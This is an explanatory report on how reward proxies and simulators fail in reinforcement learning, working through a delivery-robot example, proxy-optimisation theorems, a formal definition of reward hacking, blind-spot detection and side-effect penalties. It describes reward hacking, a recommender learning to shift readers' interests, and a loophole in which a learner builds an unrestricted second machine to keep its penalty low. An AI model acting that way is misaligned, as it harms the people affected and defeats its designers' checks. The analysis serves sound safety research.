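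Population-based training also failed with an interval of a single step, when cooperating had no time to raise later rewards, so this isn't the only explanation. Krueger and colleagues suggest that correlation is enough. A learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated in the last round, so cooperators tend to have higher immediate rewards. They found support for this in Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action from experience. A Q-learner with a discount factor of zero and no population still cooperated about 80–90% of the time in three of five runs. Because it mostly repeated its last action, it mostly received 0 for cooperating after cooperation and −0.5 for defecting after defection, which made cooperation look no worse than defection. Five runs are few, but they show that a discount factor of zero doesn't by itself make a learner short-sighted.

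The proposed remedy, context swapping, rotates N learners through N copies of the environment. Each learner moves to the next copy after every step, so another learner benefits from whatever it has changed. This reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level seen in ordinary training in both tests. The main exception was a population of ten with an interval of one step, which still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

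Krueger and colleagues then built a simple model of a news service. Showing readers an article increased their interest in its topic, and readers who liked what they saw became more likely to return. The model therefore included influence on readers from the start, and the experiment tested whether the training method would increase it. Over 20 trials, population-based training with 20 learners produced accurate predictions sooner than ordinary training, but it also changed readers' interests faster and further, and changed the mix of readers faster. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of reader was left. The extra influence appeared only in learners with accuracy above 60%. Below that, population-based training changed readers less than ordinary training did, so a test on weak learners could have missed the problem. Context swapping, which had worked in both simpler tests, was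 not effective here.

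## Real effects that the utility function leaves out

The score in Krueger and colleagues' news service measured how well the service predicted clicks and had no term for changes in readers' interests. The delivery robot's simulated utility likewise has no term for the worker on the short route. Such omissions can cause harm even if the simulator's transition probabilities are exactly right.

### Omitted effects, wrong weights and dynamics errors

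An omitted effect is a real consequence that changes the full utility but not the simulated utility. It exists wherever the state map φ merges real states that differ in full utility, so its size at a simulated state z is

max U(s) − min U(s), over all real states s with φ(s) = z

For the delivery robot's state "short", this difference is 10 − (−40) = 50. For "long" and "detour" it is 0, because each stands for a single real outcome.

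Designers can tell an omitted effect from other errors by what would fix it. Suppose customers mind delays more than the designers thought, and a trip by the detour should have a utility of −2 instead of 4. The simulator already represents that trip, so the designers only need to change one number in the utility function. The blocked street is a dynamics error, which they can fix by changing a transition probability. Neither fix works for the trip past the worker, because the simulator has no separate state for it. The designers have to add that state before they can give the trip its own utility.

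Giving "short" the average utility of the two merged trips would also keep the robot off the short route, but the robot needs the additional state to act differently when the worker is there. Suppose the real robot could stop until the worker steps aside, which would make the trip worth 9. A robot that recognises workers could take the short route and wait only when it meets one, for an average utility of 0.25 × 4 + 0.60 × 10 + 0.15 × 9 = 8.35, compared with 8 for the long route. A robot that can't tell the two situations apart would have to wait on every open trip, for an average of 0.25 × 4 + 0.75 × 9 = 7.75, so it does better on the long route.

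### Why optimisation can drive missing features down

The worker happens to be on the short route, but other omitted effects get worse because improving them would use resources that the learner can spend on its score. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell published a model of this process in 2020. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* explains and criticises that model.

The model describes the world by n features, such as a person's wellbeing or the amount of beauty in the world, each represented by a number with a minimum value. The full utility depends on all n features, but the proxy depends on only some of them. The proxy therefore acts like a state map that drops the remaining features, so it omits any effects on them.

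The model represents limited resources with a cost function c, which assigns a cost to each state. Only states with c(s) ≤ 0 are feasible. The full utility, the proxy and the cost are all continuous and strictly increasing in every feature they cover, so more of any feature raises both the full utility and the cost. Optimisation is any sequence of feasible states whose proxy utility approaches the highest feasible value. The model makes no assumption about the path and contains no uncertainty.

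From these premises, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the sequence settles on a final state, every feature that the proxy omits has its lowest possible value there. If one of these features were still above its minimum, lowering it slightly would free some resources without changing the proxy, and using them on a feature that the proxy covers would raise the proxy. The state could therefore not have been the one with the highest proxy value. Neth gives the example of a university department that maximises its number of publications until it floods journals with variations of the same paper.

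Neth also gives an example with two features, happiness x and beauty y. The full utility is x + y, neither feature can fall below 0, and a state is affordable if 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. The best affordable state has about 3.32 of each, for a full utility of 6.64. The proxy counts only happiness, and optimisation starts at 3 of each, which leaves some resources unspent. The table follows one possible path, on which beauty falls only when the resources run out (the intermediate rows were calculated for this report).

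| Stage | Happiness (the proxy) | Beauty | Full utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3.00 | 3 | 6.00 |
| No spare resources left | 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| Trading beauty for happiness | 4.00 | 2 | 6.00 |
| Further trading | 4.17 | 1 | 5.17 |
| End | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

At first, the unused resources provide more happiness without reducing beauty. After that, each further unit of happiness reduces beauty by at least 1.5 units, and the loss per unit keeps rising.

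### When the full utility actually falls

The theorem about unmentioned features doesn't by itself show that the full utility falls, because gains in the mentioned features might outweigh the losses. For example, if the full utility were x + 2y, the constraint x + y ≤ 5 and the proxy y, then putting all 5 units into y would also maximize the full utility.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore add a condition that Neth calls Compactness. For every level of full utility, the set of affordable states at or above that level must be bounded and include its own edges. This set ignores the features' lower limits. Roughly, the condition means that nobody can keep exchanging one feature for another forever without exceeding the budget or falling below the level. If it holds, then for every proxy and every level of full utility, however bad, there is an unmentioned feature such that, if its lower limit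 is low enough, optimisation ends with full utility at or below that level. The converse is also true, so the condition is both necessary and sufficient for this result.

The happiness example meets this condition. If beauty could fall to −100 instead of 0, the optimiser would gain only 0.07 units of happiness from the change, but the full utility would be about −95.7 instead of 4.25.

Neth objects that the result depends on how low the missing features can go, and in practice their limits may be high enough to prevent serious damage. If optimisation in the original example starts at 2 of each feature, the full utility rises from 4 to 4.25, because beauty can't fall below 0. Neth also objects that Compactness excludes every utility function with a lowest value. If the utility level is set below that value, every feasible state meets it, and features can fall without limit within that set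 of states. Yet proxy optimisation can still do harm when there is a limit to how bad things can get. For example, Neth maps x + y into the range from 0 to 1 while keeping the order of all states. The optimiser then makes the same bad trades, but Compactness fails.

Neth suggests two conditions to replace it. Minimal Balance requires that in every best feasible state, at least one unmentioned feature is above its minimum. Maximising the proxy then can't produce the best state, although it may still improve on the starting point. Actual Balance, which is stronger, requires that some unmentioned feature is above its minimum today, and that letting it fall to the minimum would make things worse than they are today, whatever happened to the other features. Under this condition, maximising the proxy must leave things worse than they started. The example meets Actual Balance if each feature starts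 at 3, because the full utility is then 6 and no feasible state without beauty exceeds 4.25. It doesn't meet the condition if each feature starts at 2.

Actual Balance is close to assuming its conclusion, since it includes the premise that losing the feature would be worse than the status quo. It is still useful because designers can examine it one feature at a time. For example, they can ask whether any gain in delivery speed would make up for robots keeping no distance from pedestrians.

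Whether optimisation makes an omitted effect worse depends on whether the effect competes with the score for resources, so the theorem's assumption that it does also needs checking. Keeping a distance from pedestrians takes time, so training for speed will push the distance towards its minimum. But a shorter route also saves electricity, so training for speed would reduce electricity use even if the designers forgot to score it. The theorem doesn't cover this case because saving electricity uses up nothing that the robot needs for speed.

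Neth acknowledges that the results concern the long run and do not show how fast the features decline. The model also assumes that the optimiser causes every change, but real changes can have other causes, which may hide the optimiser's damage or be mistaken for it.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose changing the proxy during optimisation. At each stage, the proxy covers the features whose increase adds the most and the least full utility for the resources it uses, while the other features stay constant. Given Compactness, this leads to the best feasible state. However, as Neth points out, it requires measurements of every feature and of the full utility, and designers use a proxy because they lack these measurements. Neth more modestly suggests stopping when the full utility begins to fall, which is similar to the early stopping that Karwowski and colleagues propose. This still depends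 on someone noticing the fall. A company would hear about an injured worker quickly, but it might take years to learn that elderly residents had stopped using a street full of robots.

### The formal definition of reward hacking

Researchers use "reward hacking" loosely for a learner that scores well in a way its designers didn't want. Skalse, Howe and colleagues gave the term a formal definition in 2022. A proxy is hackable with respect to the full utility, over a given set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ with

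V_proxy(π′) > V_proxy(π) and V_full(π′) < V_full(π)

A proxy utility is hackable if some change of policy increases the proxy value but reduces the full value. The robot's simulated utility is hackable because switching from the long route to the short one raises the simulated value from 8 to 10 but lowers the full value on the real streets from 8 to 1.

Skalse and colleagues also proved that almost every imperfect proxy is hackable if the learner can choose among all policies, including those that pick actions at random. The only exceptions are when the proxy ranks all policies exactly as the full utility does, or when one of the two functions gives every policy the same value. The geometry behind Goodhart's law explains why. If two rewards point in different directions, some small change in policy raises one and lowers the other.

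A smaller set of policies can be safe. If the robot could only stay at the depot or take the long route, its simulated values would be 0 and 8, the same as its full values, so it could not raise its simulated value while lowering its full value. The definition covers wrong weights as well as omitted effects. Because it is a yes-or-no test, it doesn't measure how much harm a hackable proxy could do or how likely training is to find the harmful policy.

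### Forgetting a value and misjudging its weight

A simple model of shopping shows why forgetting something can be much worse than misjudging it. An agent divides a household's budget among several goods. Good j has a weight p_j, the weights add up to 1, and f_j is the share of the budget that the agent spends on it. Apart from a constant that depends on prices and the size of the budget, the household's utility is

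Σ_j p_j ln f_j

The best choice is to spend in proportion to the weights, so f_j = p_j. If the agent works with wrong weights q_j, it spends q_j on each good, and the household loses

Σ_j p_j ln(p_j / q_j)

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the true weights from the wrong ones. The table shows the loss for two goods that matter equally to the household. The last column gives the cut in the total budget that would do the same damage if the agent had the right weights.

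| Agent's weights | Loss | Equivalent budget cut |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.02 | 2% |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.51 | 40% |
| 0.999 and 0.001 | 2.76 | 94% |
| 1 and 0 | Infinite | 100% |

A moderate error in the utility function's weights does little damage because the agent still buys some of each good. If the function leaves out a good completely, the agent buys none of it, and no amount of the other good can compensate.

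The contrast between wrong weights and a missing term depends on diminishing returns, which the logarithm builds in. Suppose two goods have the same price, and each unit gives the household a utility of 1 for the first good and 1.1 for the second. An agent that wrongly values the second at 0.9 will spend the whole budget on the first, just like an agent whose utility function omits the second. The infinite loss also comes from the logarithm. In Neth's example, where beauty can't fall below 0, omitting beauty loses 6.64 − 4.25 = 2.39 points. Designers can usually tolerate rough weights if each extra unit of a good matters less than the last, but they should not expect to tolerate a missing term.

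### Finding blind spots with a supervisor's help

If nobody knows what the simulator lacks, one option is to learn where a policy trained in it goes wrong. *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a driving simulator without emergency vehicles. A car trained in it would confidently keep driving when it should pull over for an ambulance. The paper calls a simulated state a blind spot if the action the trained policy takes there is unacceptable in at least one of the real states that map to it. The robot's depot is a blind spot, because choosing the short route is unacceptable when the worker is there.

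One report of an unacceptable action proves that a state is a blind spot, but reports of acceptable actions never rule one out. For example, the robot passes the worker on 15% of its trips along the short route, so there is a 20% chance that ten such trips would show nothing wrong.

In one method for finding a learner's blind spots, a supervisor who can see the real state labels the learner's actions as acceptable or unacceptable. Some labels can be misleading. For example, if the supervisor only demonstrates the task, the learner counts every difference between its action and the demonstration as a possible error, although both actions might be acceptable. An algorithm therefore estimates how reliable the labels are and combines all the labels for each simulated state. A classifier then uses the results to predict which unvisited states are blind spots. Because blind spots are rare, it trains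 on extra copies of the known ones. When the learner reaches a state that the classifier flags, it asks the supervisor what to do.

Ramakrishnan and colleagues tested this on two simple video games, each with a training version and a modified version that stood in for reality. In Catcher, the learner moves a paddle towards falling fruit. In the modified version, some of the fruit on the right is bad, and the learner should move away from it. It loses 100 points for being directly under bad fruit, but it can't see which fruit is bad. In FlappyBird, the learner steers a bird between pipes and earns a small reward for flying high. In the modified version, some pipes are copper, and the learner loses 100 points for flying high near them, but it can't tell copper from steel.

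The supervisor was a program that had learned the modified game with the missing feature visible, and no people took part. A strict supervisor accepted only the best action, while a lenient one rejected only the more serious mistakes.

The classifier's F1 score is 1 if it finds every blind spot without false alarms. When a strict supervisor judged the learner's actions in randomly chosen Catcher states, the score on unvisited states was 0.99. Real supervisors would watch or demonstrate whole games, however, and the score fell to between 0.45 and 0.48 when the strict supervisor did so. With a lenient supervisor, it was 0.52 for corrections during play, 0.27 for demonstrations, and 0.15 for demonstrations in which the supervisor also reviewed each disagreement. The next table shows what happened in FlappyBird when the learner used the classifier to decide when to ask for help.

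| Source of labels | Reward, strict supervisor | Requests for help | Reward, lenient supervisor | Requests for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (never asks) | −319 | 0% | −316 | 0% |
| Demonstrations | −198 | 20% | −186 | 23% |
| Demonstrations and review | −151 | 25% | −373 | 5% |
| Corrections | −147 | 21% | −125 | 14% |
| None (always asks) | 13 | 100% | 13 | 100% |

With corrections from a lenient supervisor, the learner recovered 58% of the difference between never asking and always asking, while asking 14% of the time. With reviewed demonstrations from a lenient supervisor, however, it did worse than if it had never asked. An expert flies low near copper pipes, so the demonstrations never reached the dangerous states. The review then marked the learner's early deviations as acceptable, and the learner flew high without asking for help. Imitation learning from an expert's recordings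 has the same weakness.

The method also assumes that blind spots are associated with something the learner can observe. A car might not recognise an ambulance, but it may detect an unusually large vehicle. In the robot's simulator, the depot looks the same on every trip, so a classifier could only flag all trips or none. If the simulator recorded the time of day and the worker came only in the morning, the robot could ask for help in the morning and deliver without help in the afternoon. As with ASTRA, this works only if whoever judges the trips counts the harm.

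### When a finer model divides an old state

Adding a state to the simulator raises the question of what utility that state should have. Stuart Armstrong, an AI alignment researcher, uses the term "model splintering" for cases where an old concept or utility function no longer has a clear meaning in a more detailed model. *Technical model refinement formalism* (2020) defines a model as M = (F, E, Q), where F is a set of features, E is the set of situations the model covers, and Q gives their probabilities.

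A second model M* = (F*, E*, Q*) refines M if two conditions hold. There must be a map q from some or all of the situations in E* to those in E, such that every old situation has at least one new counterpart. The new probabilities, grouped by this map, must also be at least as good as the old ones by some standard of accuracy and simplicity. A refactoring of an old reward function R is a new one, R*, with

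R*(e*) = R(q(e*))

for each new situation e* that the map covers. A refactoring is "natural" if it is also simple in some sense, which the formalism leaves open. If there is no unique natural refactoring, the refinement splinters the reward function.

Suppose every object in a factory is either a red cube or a blue egg, and a robot earns a point for each red cube it collects. "One point per red object" and "one point per cube" describe this reward equally well. If a blue cube arrives, it earns a point only under the second description, and the original reward gives no reason to prefer either one.

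In the delivery robot's case, the test's result depends on which trips the map q covers. If q sends the trip past the worker to "short", as φ does, then every refactoring must assign it 10, so the test finds no splintering and misses the harm. The designers could instead say that their utilities were meant only for empty streets and leave this trip out of q. Then "the utility of the route" and "the utility of the route if nobody is near" agree on every old situation but disagree on the new one. The test detects the problem in this case, but only because the designers were careful about what the old utility function covered.

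*Reward splintering for AI design* recommends that when a preference could be extended in several ways, an AI use a conservative mix of them and at first check its choices with people. Suppose the robot's model includes the worker, and the robot cautiously gives any trip past him a utility of 4, the lowest it knows. The short route would then be worth 0.25 × 4 + 0.60 × 10 + 0.15 × 4 = 7.6, and the robot would choose the long route, although nobody had told it about the −40. The caution works here partly by luck. If the worker were present on only 5% of open trips, the short route would be worth about 8.3 under the same caution, and the robot would take it. With the −40 counted, the short route would be worth about 6.6, well below the long route's 8.

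Later versions of the formalism compare two models through a relation between their possible worlds. *Generalised models* treats two models that fit together as consistent views of one underlying reality, and extends the idea to models that fit imperfectly. In the exact version, no set of worlds may have a higher probability than the worlds related to it in the other model. The robot's original simulator fails because the detour has a probability of 0.25 in reality and 0 in the simulator. Once the engineers correct the simulated probability, the simulator passes despite the omitted effect, because the conditions cover only probabilities. *Examining Armstrong's category of generalized models* makes the more basic criticism that little progress is possible until someone specifies what the models and relations represent.

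A goal can also fail without any change in the learner's model. Suppose a classifier trains on pictures of black cats and white dogs and learns to go by colour. It will call a white cat a dog, although it still uses the same inputs and categories. Some researchers would reserve "splintering" for changes that a system makes to its own model, and treat unfamiliar inputs as a separate problem. The distinction helps with prevention, because engineers can watch for unfamiliar inputs but have to design the learning system to handle changes in its model. Most neural networks keep a fixed set of inputs and never refine their models in Armstrong's sense. The same is true of the delivery robot, so its designers would have to refine its model.

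One way to avoid splintering is to define the utility function only on readings from particular sensors, because those readings mean the same thing however the model changes. This keeps the old utility function intact, so it still leaves out whatever it left out before.

### The same problem in an agent that learns new physics

A designer's model can be too coarse from the start, or an agent can outgrow it later. The second case raises the problem of *ontology identification*, which is how to give a goal to an advanced agent whose representation of the world will probably change in ways its developers didn't foresee. *Ontology identification problem*, an entry on the AI alignment website Arbital, simplifies this to the task of writing a program that turns as much of the universe as possible into diamond. The amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms bound to four other carbon atoms.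 Since the goal is precise and the program may use unlimited computing power, the remaining difficulty is to find the carbon atoms in whatever model of physics the agent develops.

Suppose the agent learns to distinguish carbon atoms with six neutrons from those with eight. Its old concept of carbon covers both kinds, and both should count because both can form diamond. The robot's designers make a similar distinction when they separate trips past the worker from trips along an empty street, but those two kinds of trip should have different utilities. Deciding which distinctions matter requires a judgement about value, which neither more accurate predictions nor de Blanc's method of matching two models by their predictions can provide.

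*Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (2016) argues that the ontology identification problem is really many separate problems of unequal difficulty, and that one large group of them involves changes in how finely a model divides the world. An omitted effect belongs to this group, with the added condition that the parts differ in full utility. The diamond example deliberately omits that condition, so the robot's designers could not use a solution to it to determine the utility of a trip past the worker.

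### Penalties for side effects

Another approach tries to discourage harm without listing every kind. It subtracts a penalty from the learner's reward for changing the world more than necessary. Victoria Krakovna and colleagues proposed one such penalty, relative reachability, in 2018. It compares the present state s with a baseline b, for instance the state that would exist if the learner had done nothing:

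penalty = (1/N) Σ_x max(0, reach(b, x) − reach(s, x))

N is the number of states, and reach(s, x) measures on a scale from 0 to 1 how easily the learner can get from state s to state x. Breaking a vase incurs a penalty because the learner can no longer reach states with an intact vase.

Alexander Turner and colleagues proposed attainable utility preservation in 2019. They give the learner a set of n auxiliary goals, which can be arbitrary, and penalise actions that change how well it could pursue them:

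penalty = (1/n) Σ_i |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, nothing)|

Q_i(s, a) is the return the learner could expect on goal i if it took action a now and pursued that goal afterwards, and Q_i(s, nothing) is the return it could expect if it did nothing now and then pursued the goal. Unlike relative reachability, this penalty also applies to gains in ability, so it discourages a learner from acquiring power it doesn't need.

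With either penalty, the designers no longer have to assign a utility to every harm, but they still need a state representation that records the harm. The robot's simulator represents the trip past the worker and the trip along the empty street identically, so both incur the same penalty, however heavily it is weighted. If the designers added a variable that recorded whether the worker was injured, relative reachability would penalise an injury even if the utility function ignored it.

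The size of the penalty would depend on how many states the injury made unreachable, which is a poor measure of harm. Suppose the state has two yes-or-no variables, whether the worker is injured and whether the customer has opened the parcel, and neither event can be undone. An injury makes two of the four states unreachable, so the penalty is 0.5. Opening the parcel also rules out two states, so its penalty is the same. If the designers multiplied the penalty by 100 to reproduce the 50-point difference that the worker makes, a successful delivery would earn 10 points but lose 50 when the customer opened the parcel, and the robot would do best to stay at the depot.

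Designers could give some states more weight than others, but they would need to know which ones matter. Two situations can have the same structure but call for opposite actions. For example, a vase on a conveyor belt will soon fall off and break, and a customer will soon eat a piece of sushi on another belt. In both cases, an object will be destroyed unless the learner interferes. Most people would want it to rescue only the vase, but it can't learn this from reachability without some information about what people use vases and sushi for.

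Attainable utility preservation also has a loophole. A learner could build a second machine that pursues the main goal without restrictions and holds the learner back. The learner's ability to pursue its auxiliary goals could then stay close to the baseline, which would keep its penalty low whatever the second machine did.

Both penalties also rely on a prediction of what would have happened if the learner had done nothing. A deployed robot might have a camera that shows the worker, but if it still makes predictions with the simulator from training, those predictions will leave out the worker whether it acts or does nothing. The designers would have to extend the prediction model as well as the sensors.

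## Separating policy shift from omitted effects

The delivery robot endangers the worker for two reasons. Its utility function gives a trip past him the same score as a trip along an empty street, and training makes it pass him ten times as often as the reference policy did. Designers who see only the total damage can't tell whether to repair the utility function, repair the simulator, or limit how far training may change the policy.

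Alignment researchers have discussed a similar division informally. In one version, training leads to harmful behaviour either because the people judging it can't recognise the harm, or because the harmful situations come up in deployment but not in training. Critics object that everything in the real world shifts all the time, so "distribution shift" rules out very little. A formula can answer part of this objection by counting a shift only where it leads to states in which the simulator or the utility function is wrong. No published formula appears to do this for both kinds of error at once, but known results are enough to build one.

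### The simulation lemma

The main ingredient is the simulation lemma, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh published in 2002. It compares the value of one policy in two decision processes. Suppose at first that the simulator and the real environment have the same states and the same utility function U, and differ only in their transition probabilities. Let v_S(s) and v_R(s) be the expected returns from state s in the simulator and in reality, and let P_S(s′ | s) and P_R(s′ | s) be the transition probabilities when the policy chooses the action. Then

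v_S(s) − v_R(s) = Σ_{s′} P_S(s′ | s) · [U(s′) + γ v_S(s′)] − Σ_{s′} P_R(s′ | s) · [U(s′) + γ v_R(s′)]

The proof compares both sums with a mixed case, in which the robot takes one real step and then continues in the simulator. Subtracting and adding the return of the mixed case gives

v_S(s) − v_R(s) = δ(s) + γ Σ_{s′} P_R(s′ | s) · [v_S(s′) − v_R(s′)]

δ(s) = Σ_{s′} [P_S(s′ | s) − P_R(s′ | s)] · [U(s′) + γ v_S(s′)]

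Here δ(s) is the error from a single step. The difference on the right is the original quantity one step later, so the formula applies to it again, and so on to the end of the run:

V_S(π) − V_R(π) = E[δ(s₀) + γ δ(s₁) + γ² δ(s₂) + …]

The average is over the states s₀, s₁, s₂, … that the policy π visits in real runs, so each one-step error counts as often as the policy encounters it. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) follows this proof, and *Model-Advantage and Value-Aware Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) states the lemma as an exact equality with an additional term for differences in reward. For runs of fixed length, *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) gives a version that sums the errors step by step.

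Many papers replace the average with a worst case. In the form that *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (2026) uses,

|V_S(π) − V_R(π)| ≤ ε_R/(1 − γ) + γ ε_P R_max / (2(1 − γ)²)

where ε_R is the largest reward error for any state and action, ε_P is the largest sum of absolute differences between transition probabilities, and R_max is the highest reward, if the lowest is zero. This is half the value-loss bound for state maps, since it concerns one fixed policy and not a choice between two.

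The worst-case form can greatly overstate the error. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024) derives the smallest bound that is always valid and shows that the original is its linear approximation for small errors. The reasoning is easiest to follow if the rewards are exactly right and lie between 0 and 1. Let ε be the largest total variation distance. One can pair each simulated run with a real one so that, at each step, they stay together with probability at least 1 − ε. Once they have parted, they can differ by at most 1 per step. Adding up these differences gives

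|V_S(π) − V_R(π)| ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − ε))

With a discount factor of 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the highest possible value is 100. The original bound is 99, which is almost useless, while the tight bound is about 50.

*On Training in Imagination* (2026) also separates reward error from dynamics error, for deterministic motion where the simulated and real paths gradually diverge. Its bound requires γ · L_f · (1 + L_π) < 1, where L_f limits how much the dynamics magnify a difference between two states and L_π limits how strongly the policy reacts to that difference. With a discount factor of 0.99, L_f · (1 + L_π) must stay below about 1.01, which severely restricts a robot that steers by what it sees.

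More basically, these bounds don't help separate out policy shift, because they use the largest error anywhere and so give every policy the same value. The robot's bound is 51.5 points for both the reference policy, which has a gap of 0.9, and the trained policy, which has a gap of 9.

A version in *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) averages over the states that the policy visits in the learned model instead of in reality. Both choices are valid. If the mixed case takes one simulated step and then continues in reality, the same proof gives an average over simulated runs, with v_R in place of v_S inside δ. Engineers then know which states the policy visits but not the values, the reverse of the version above.

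### One formula for both errors

The robot's simulator and real environment have different states and different utilities, so the lemma needs two changes. The state map φ has to convert each real state into a simulated one before any comparison, and the mixed case has to score its real step by the simulated utility. The same subtraction then leaves a further error at each step, namely the simulated utility of the state reached minus its full utility. The gap becomes

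G(π) = V_S(π) − V_R(π) = D(π) + O(π)

D(π) = E[Σ_t γ^t · δ(s_t)]

O(π) = E[Σ_t γ^t · (U_S(φ(s_{t+1})) − U(s_{t+1}))]

V_S uses the simulated utility and V_R the full utility. D is the dynamics error, with the real probabilities grouped by φ and the simulated utility inside δ. O contains the omitted effects. D and O are both averages over the states that π visits in reality. Their combination follows directly from the simulation lemma and the state map, though it isn't a published theorem. It also separates the change of environment from the change of utility, which would be mixed together in a single subtraction.

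The designers can now compare the trained policy π with the reference policy π₀:

G(π) = D(π₀) + O(π₀) + [D(π) − D(π₀)] + [O(π) − O(π₀)]

The brackets contain the part of the gap that policy shift adds.

Scoring the real trips by the simulated utility is an easier way to calculate D and O than working out δ. D is the simulated value minus this score, and O is this score minus the true value. On real streets, a short trip has an average simulated utility of 8.5 and an average full utility of 1, while a long trip is worth 8 by either measure.

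| | Reference policy | Trained policy | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated value | 8.2 | 10 | +1.8 |
| Real trips, scored by the simulated utility | 8.05 | 8.5 | +0.45 |
| True value | 7.3 | 1 | −6.3 |
| Dynamics error, D | 0.15 | 1.5 | +1.35 |
| Omitted effects, O | 0.75 | 7.5 | +6.75 |
| Gap, G | 0.9 | 9 | +8.1 |

Training raises the simulated score by 1.8 points and lowers the true value by 6.3. Policy shift accounts for 8.1 points of the final 9-point gap, most of it through the omitted effect. A company that tested both policies on real streets but kept the simulated utility would see an improvement from 8.05 to 8.5.

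### What the split depends on

Policy shift causes a gap only when the simulator or the utility function is wrong. If both were exactly right, D and O would be zero for every policy. The 8.1 points arose because the new policy encountered existing errors more often. The designers could have prevented this by removing the errors or keeping the old policy.

The amount of the gap attributed to policy shift also depends on the reference policy. If the designers had checked their simulator under a policy that took the short route half the time, the gap under that policy would have been 4.5, and policy shift would account for the other 4.5. If they had checked it under a policy that never took the short route, they would have found no gap, and policy shift would account for all 9. The trained robot behaves the same way in both cases, so a claim like "90% of the gap is due to policy shift" means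 little without the reference policy.

The split between dynamics error and omitted effects also depends on the order of the corrections. The formula changes the dynamics first and the utility second. Suppose the designers instead began by replacing the simulated utility of "short" with the average full utility of the two merged trips, which is 0. The simulated value of the trained policy would fall from 10 to 0, so the omitted effect would account for 10 points. Correcting the dynamics would then raise the value to 1, because a blocked street keeps the robot away from the worker, so the dynamics error would be −1. The total would still be 9. The formula's order is more practical because its intermediate score, 8.5, comes from real trips.

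Two further complications don't arise in the robot example. In longer runs, δ contains the value of continuing with the policy in the simulator, so changing the policy can alter the dynamics error at a state as well as how often the policy visits it. O also includes wrong weights, so if the detour should score −2 instead of 4, as in the earlier case, O would rise by 0.25 × 6 = 1.5 points for the trained policy. To tell a wrong weight from an omitted effect, the designers have to check whether the utility error varies among real states that share a simulated state.

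### Comparing remedies

Each remedy acts on a different part of the formula.

| Remedy | Resulting policy | Simulated value | True value | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Always short | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| Correct the probability of a blocked street | Always short | 8.5 | 1 | 7.5 |
| Represent the worker, with a utility of −40 | Always long | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Hold the short route at 10% of trips | Reference policy | 8.2 | 7.3 | 0.9 |

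Correcting the dynamics makes the simulator more accurate and shrinks the gap by 1.5 points. But the worker is no safer, because 8.5 is still higher than 8 and the robot makes the same choice.

Representing the worker makes the robot choose the long route even if the simulator still has no blocked street, because the short route is then worth only 0 on average. The designers don't need exact numbers for this. If they also correct the probability of a blocked street, the long route is better whenever the utility of a trip past the worker is below about 6.7. If they make the same correction but keep that utility at −40, the robot takes the long route as long as they think a worker is present on more than 1.3% of open trips. The gap is then zero, but only because the robot no longer takes the short route, which the simulator may still model incorrectly.

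The designers can hold the short route at 10% without knowing about the worker. This keeps the gap at a size they have already seen, as KL limits on training are meant to do. However, the robot still passes the worker on 1.5% of deliveries, and the restriction reduces value when the proxy is right. If no worker ever used the street, always taking the short route would be worth 8.5, and the restricted policy only 8.05.

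Some experimental evidence supports matching the remedy to the error. *Sim2Signal* (2026), a benchmark for programs that control traffic lights, introduces observation, action, transition and reward gaps separately. Methods that estimated what had changed generally recovered more consistently than general robustness training, such as domain randomisation. The severity of a gap poorly predicted how well a remedy would work. The benchmark doesn't yet include lane closures, pedestrians or several gaps at once, so it has not tested the robot's combination of a blocked street and an unscored worker.

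### When use of the street brings more workers

So far the streets have stayed the same whatever the robot did. Now suppose that heavy use of the short route damages the pavement and brings repair crews, so that a worker is present on 0.4 of open trips when the robot always goes that way. The average full utility of a short trip falls to

0.25 × 4 + 0.45 × 10 + 0.30 × (−40) = −6.5

The gap is now 16.5 points, of which 1.5 are dynamics error and 15 are the omitted effect. If designers had measured an omitted effect of 7.5 points per short trip under the reference policy and multiplied it by the new number of short trips, they would have predicted half of those 15 points.

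The equation G = D + O still holds for each policy separately, but we can no longer assume that policy shift only changes how often the robot meets a fixed error. The omitted effect grows by 14.25 points, from 0.75 to 15. More short trips with the old number of workers would add 6.75 points, and more workers with the old number of short trips would add 0.75. The remaining 6.75 points arise only when both increase, so there is no principled way to assign them to the robot's new route or to the changed street.

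As with the running robot's motor wear, adding the condition of the pavement to the model's state can restore the split between policy shift and omitted effects, but the designers have to know that pavement matters. Auto-induced shifts, such as a news service changing its readers, cause the same difficulty.

### Errors that an experiment can reveal

Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim-to-Real Gap & Think Like a Scientist*, divide a simulator's error according to what an experiment could reveal. In their example, a planner has a simulator built from the historical records of a health programme that sends out vans to test people for HIV. If staff used to send a van to a neighbourhood only when they expected many cases, the planner can't tell from the records whether a high yield came from the neighbourhood or from the staff's timing.

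Their real world has an observed state and a hidden state, while the simulator has only the observed one. The hidden state therefore contains the details that merge real states in the robot's map. Parikh and colleagues set aside one source of error, the loss from ignoring what the past reveals about the hidden state, on the assumption that its effects fade quickly. They divide the remaining error into two parts. A calibration–deployment shift, ε^h, arises if the hidden state is distributed differently in use than in the records, or was related to the actions that people chose. A misspecification residual, ε^m, arises from limited data and from a family of models that can't represent the truth. For any policy that relies on observed states, the simulator's value is wrong by at most

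2/(1 − γ) · (ε_r^h + ε_r^m) + 2γR_max/(1 − γ)² · (ε_p^h + ε_p^m)

where r marks errors in reward and p errors in transitions. The constants are looser than in the worst-case lemma above, by factors of 2 and 4.

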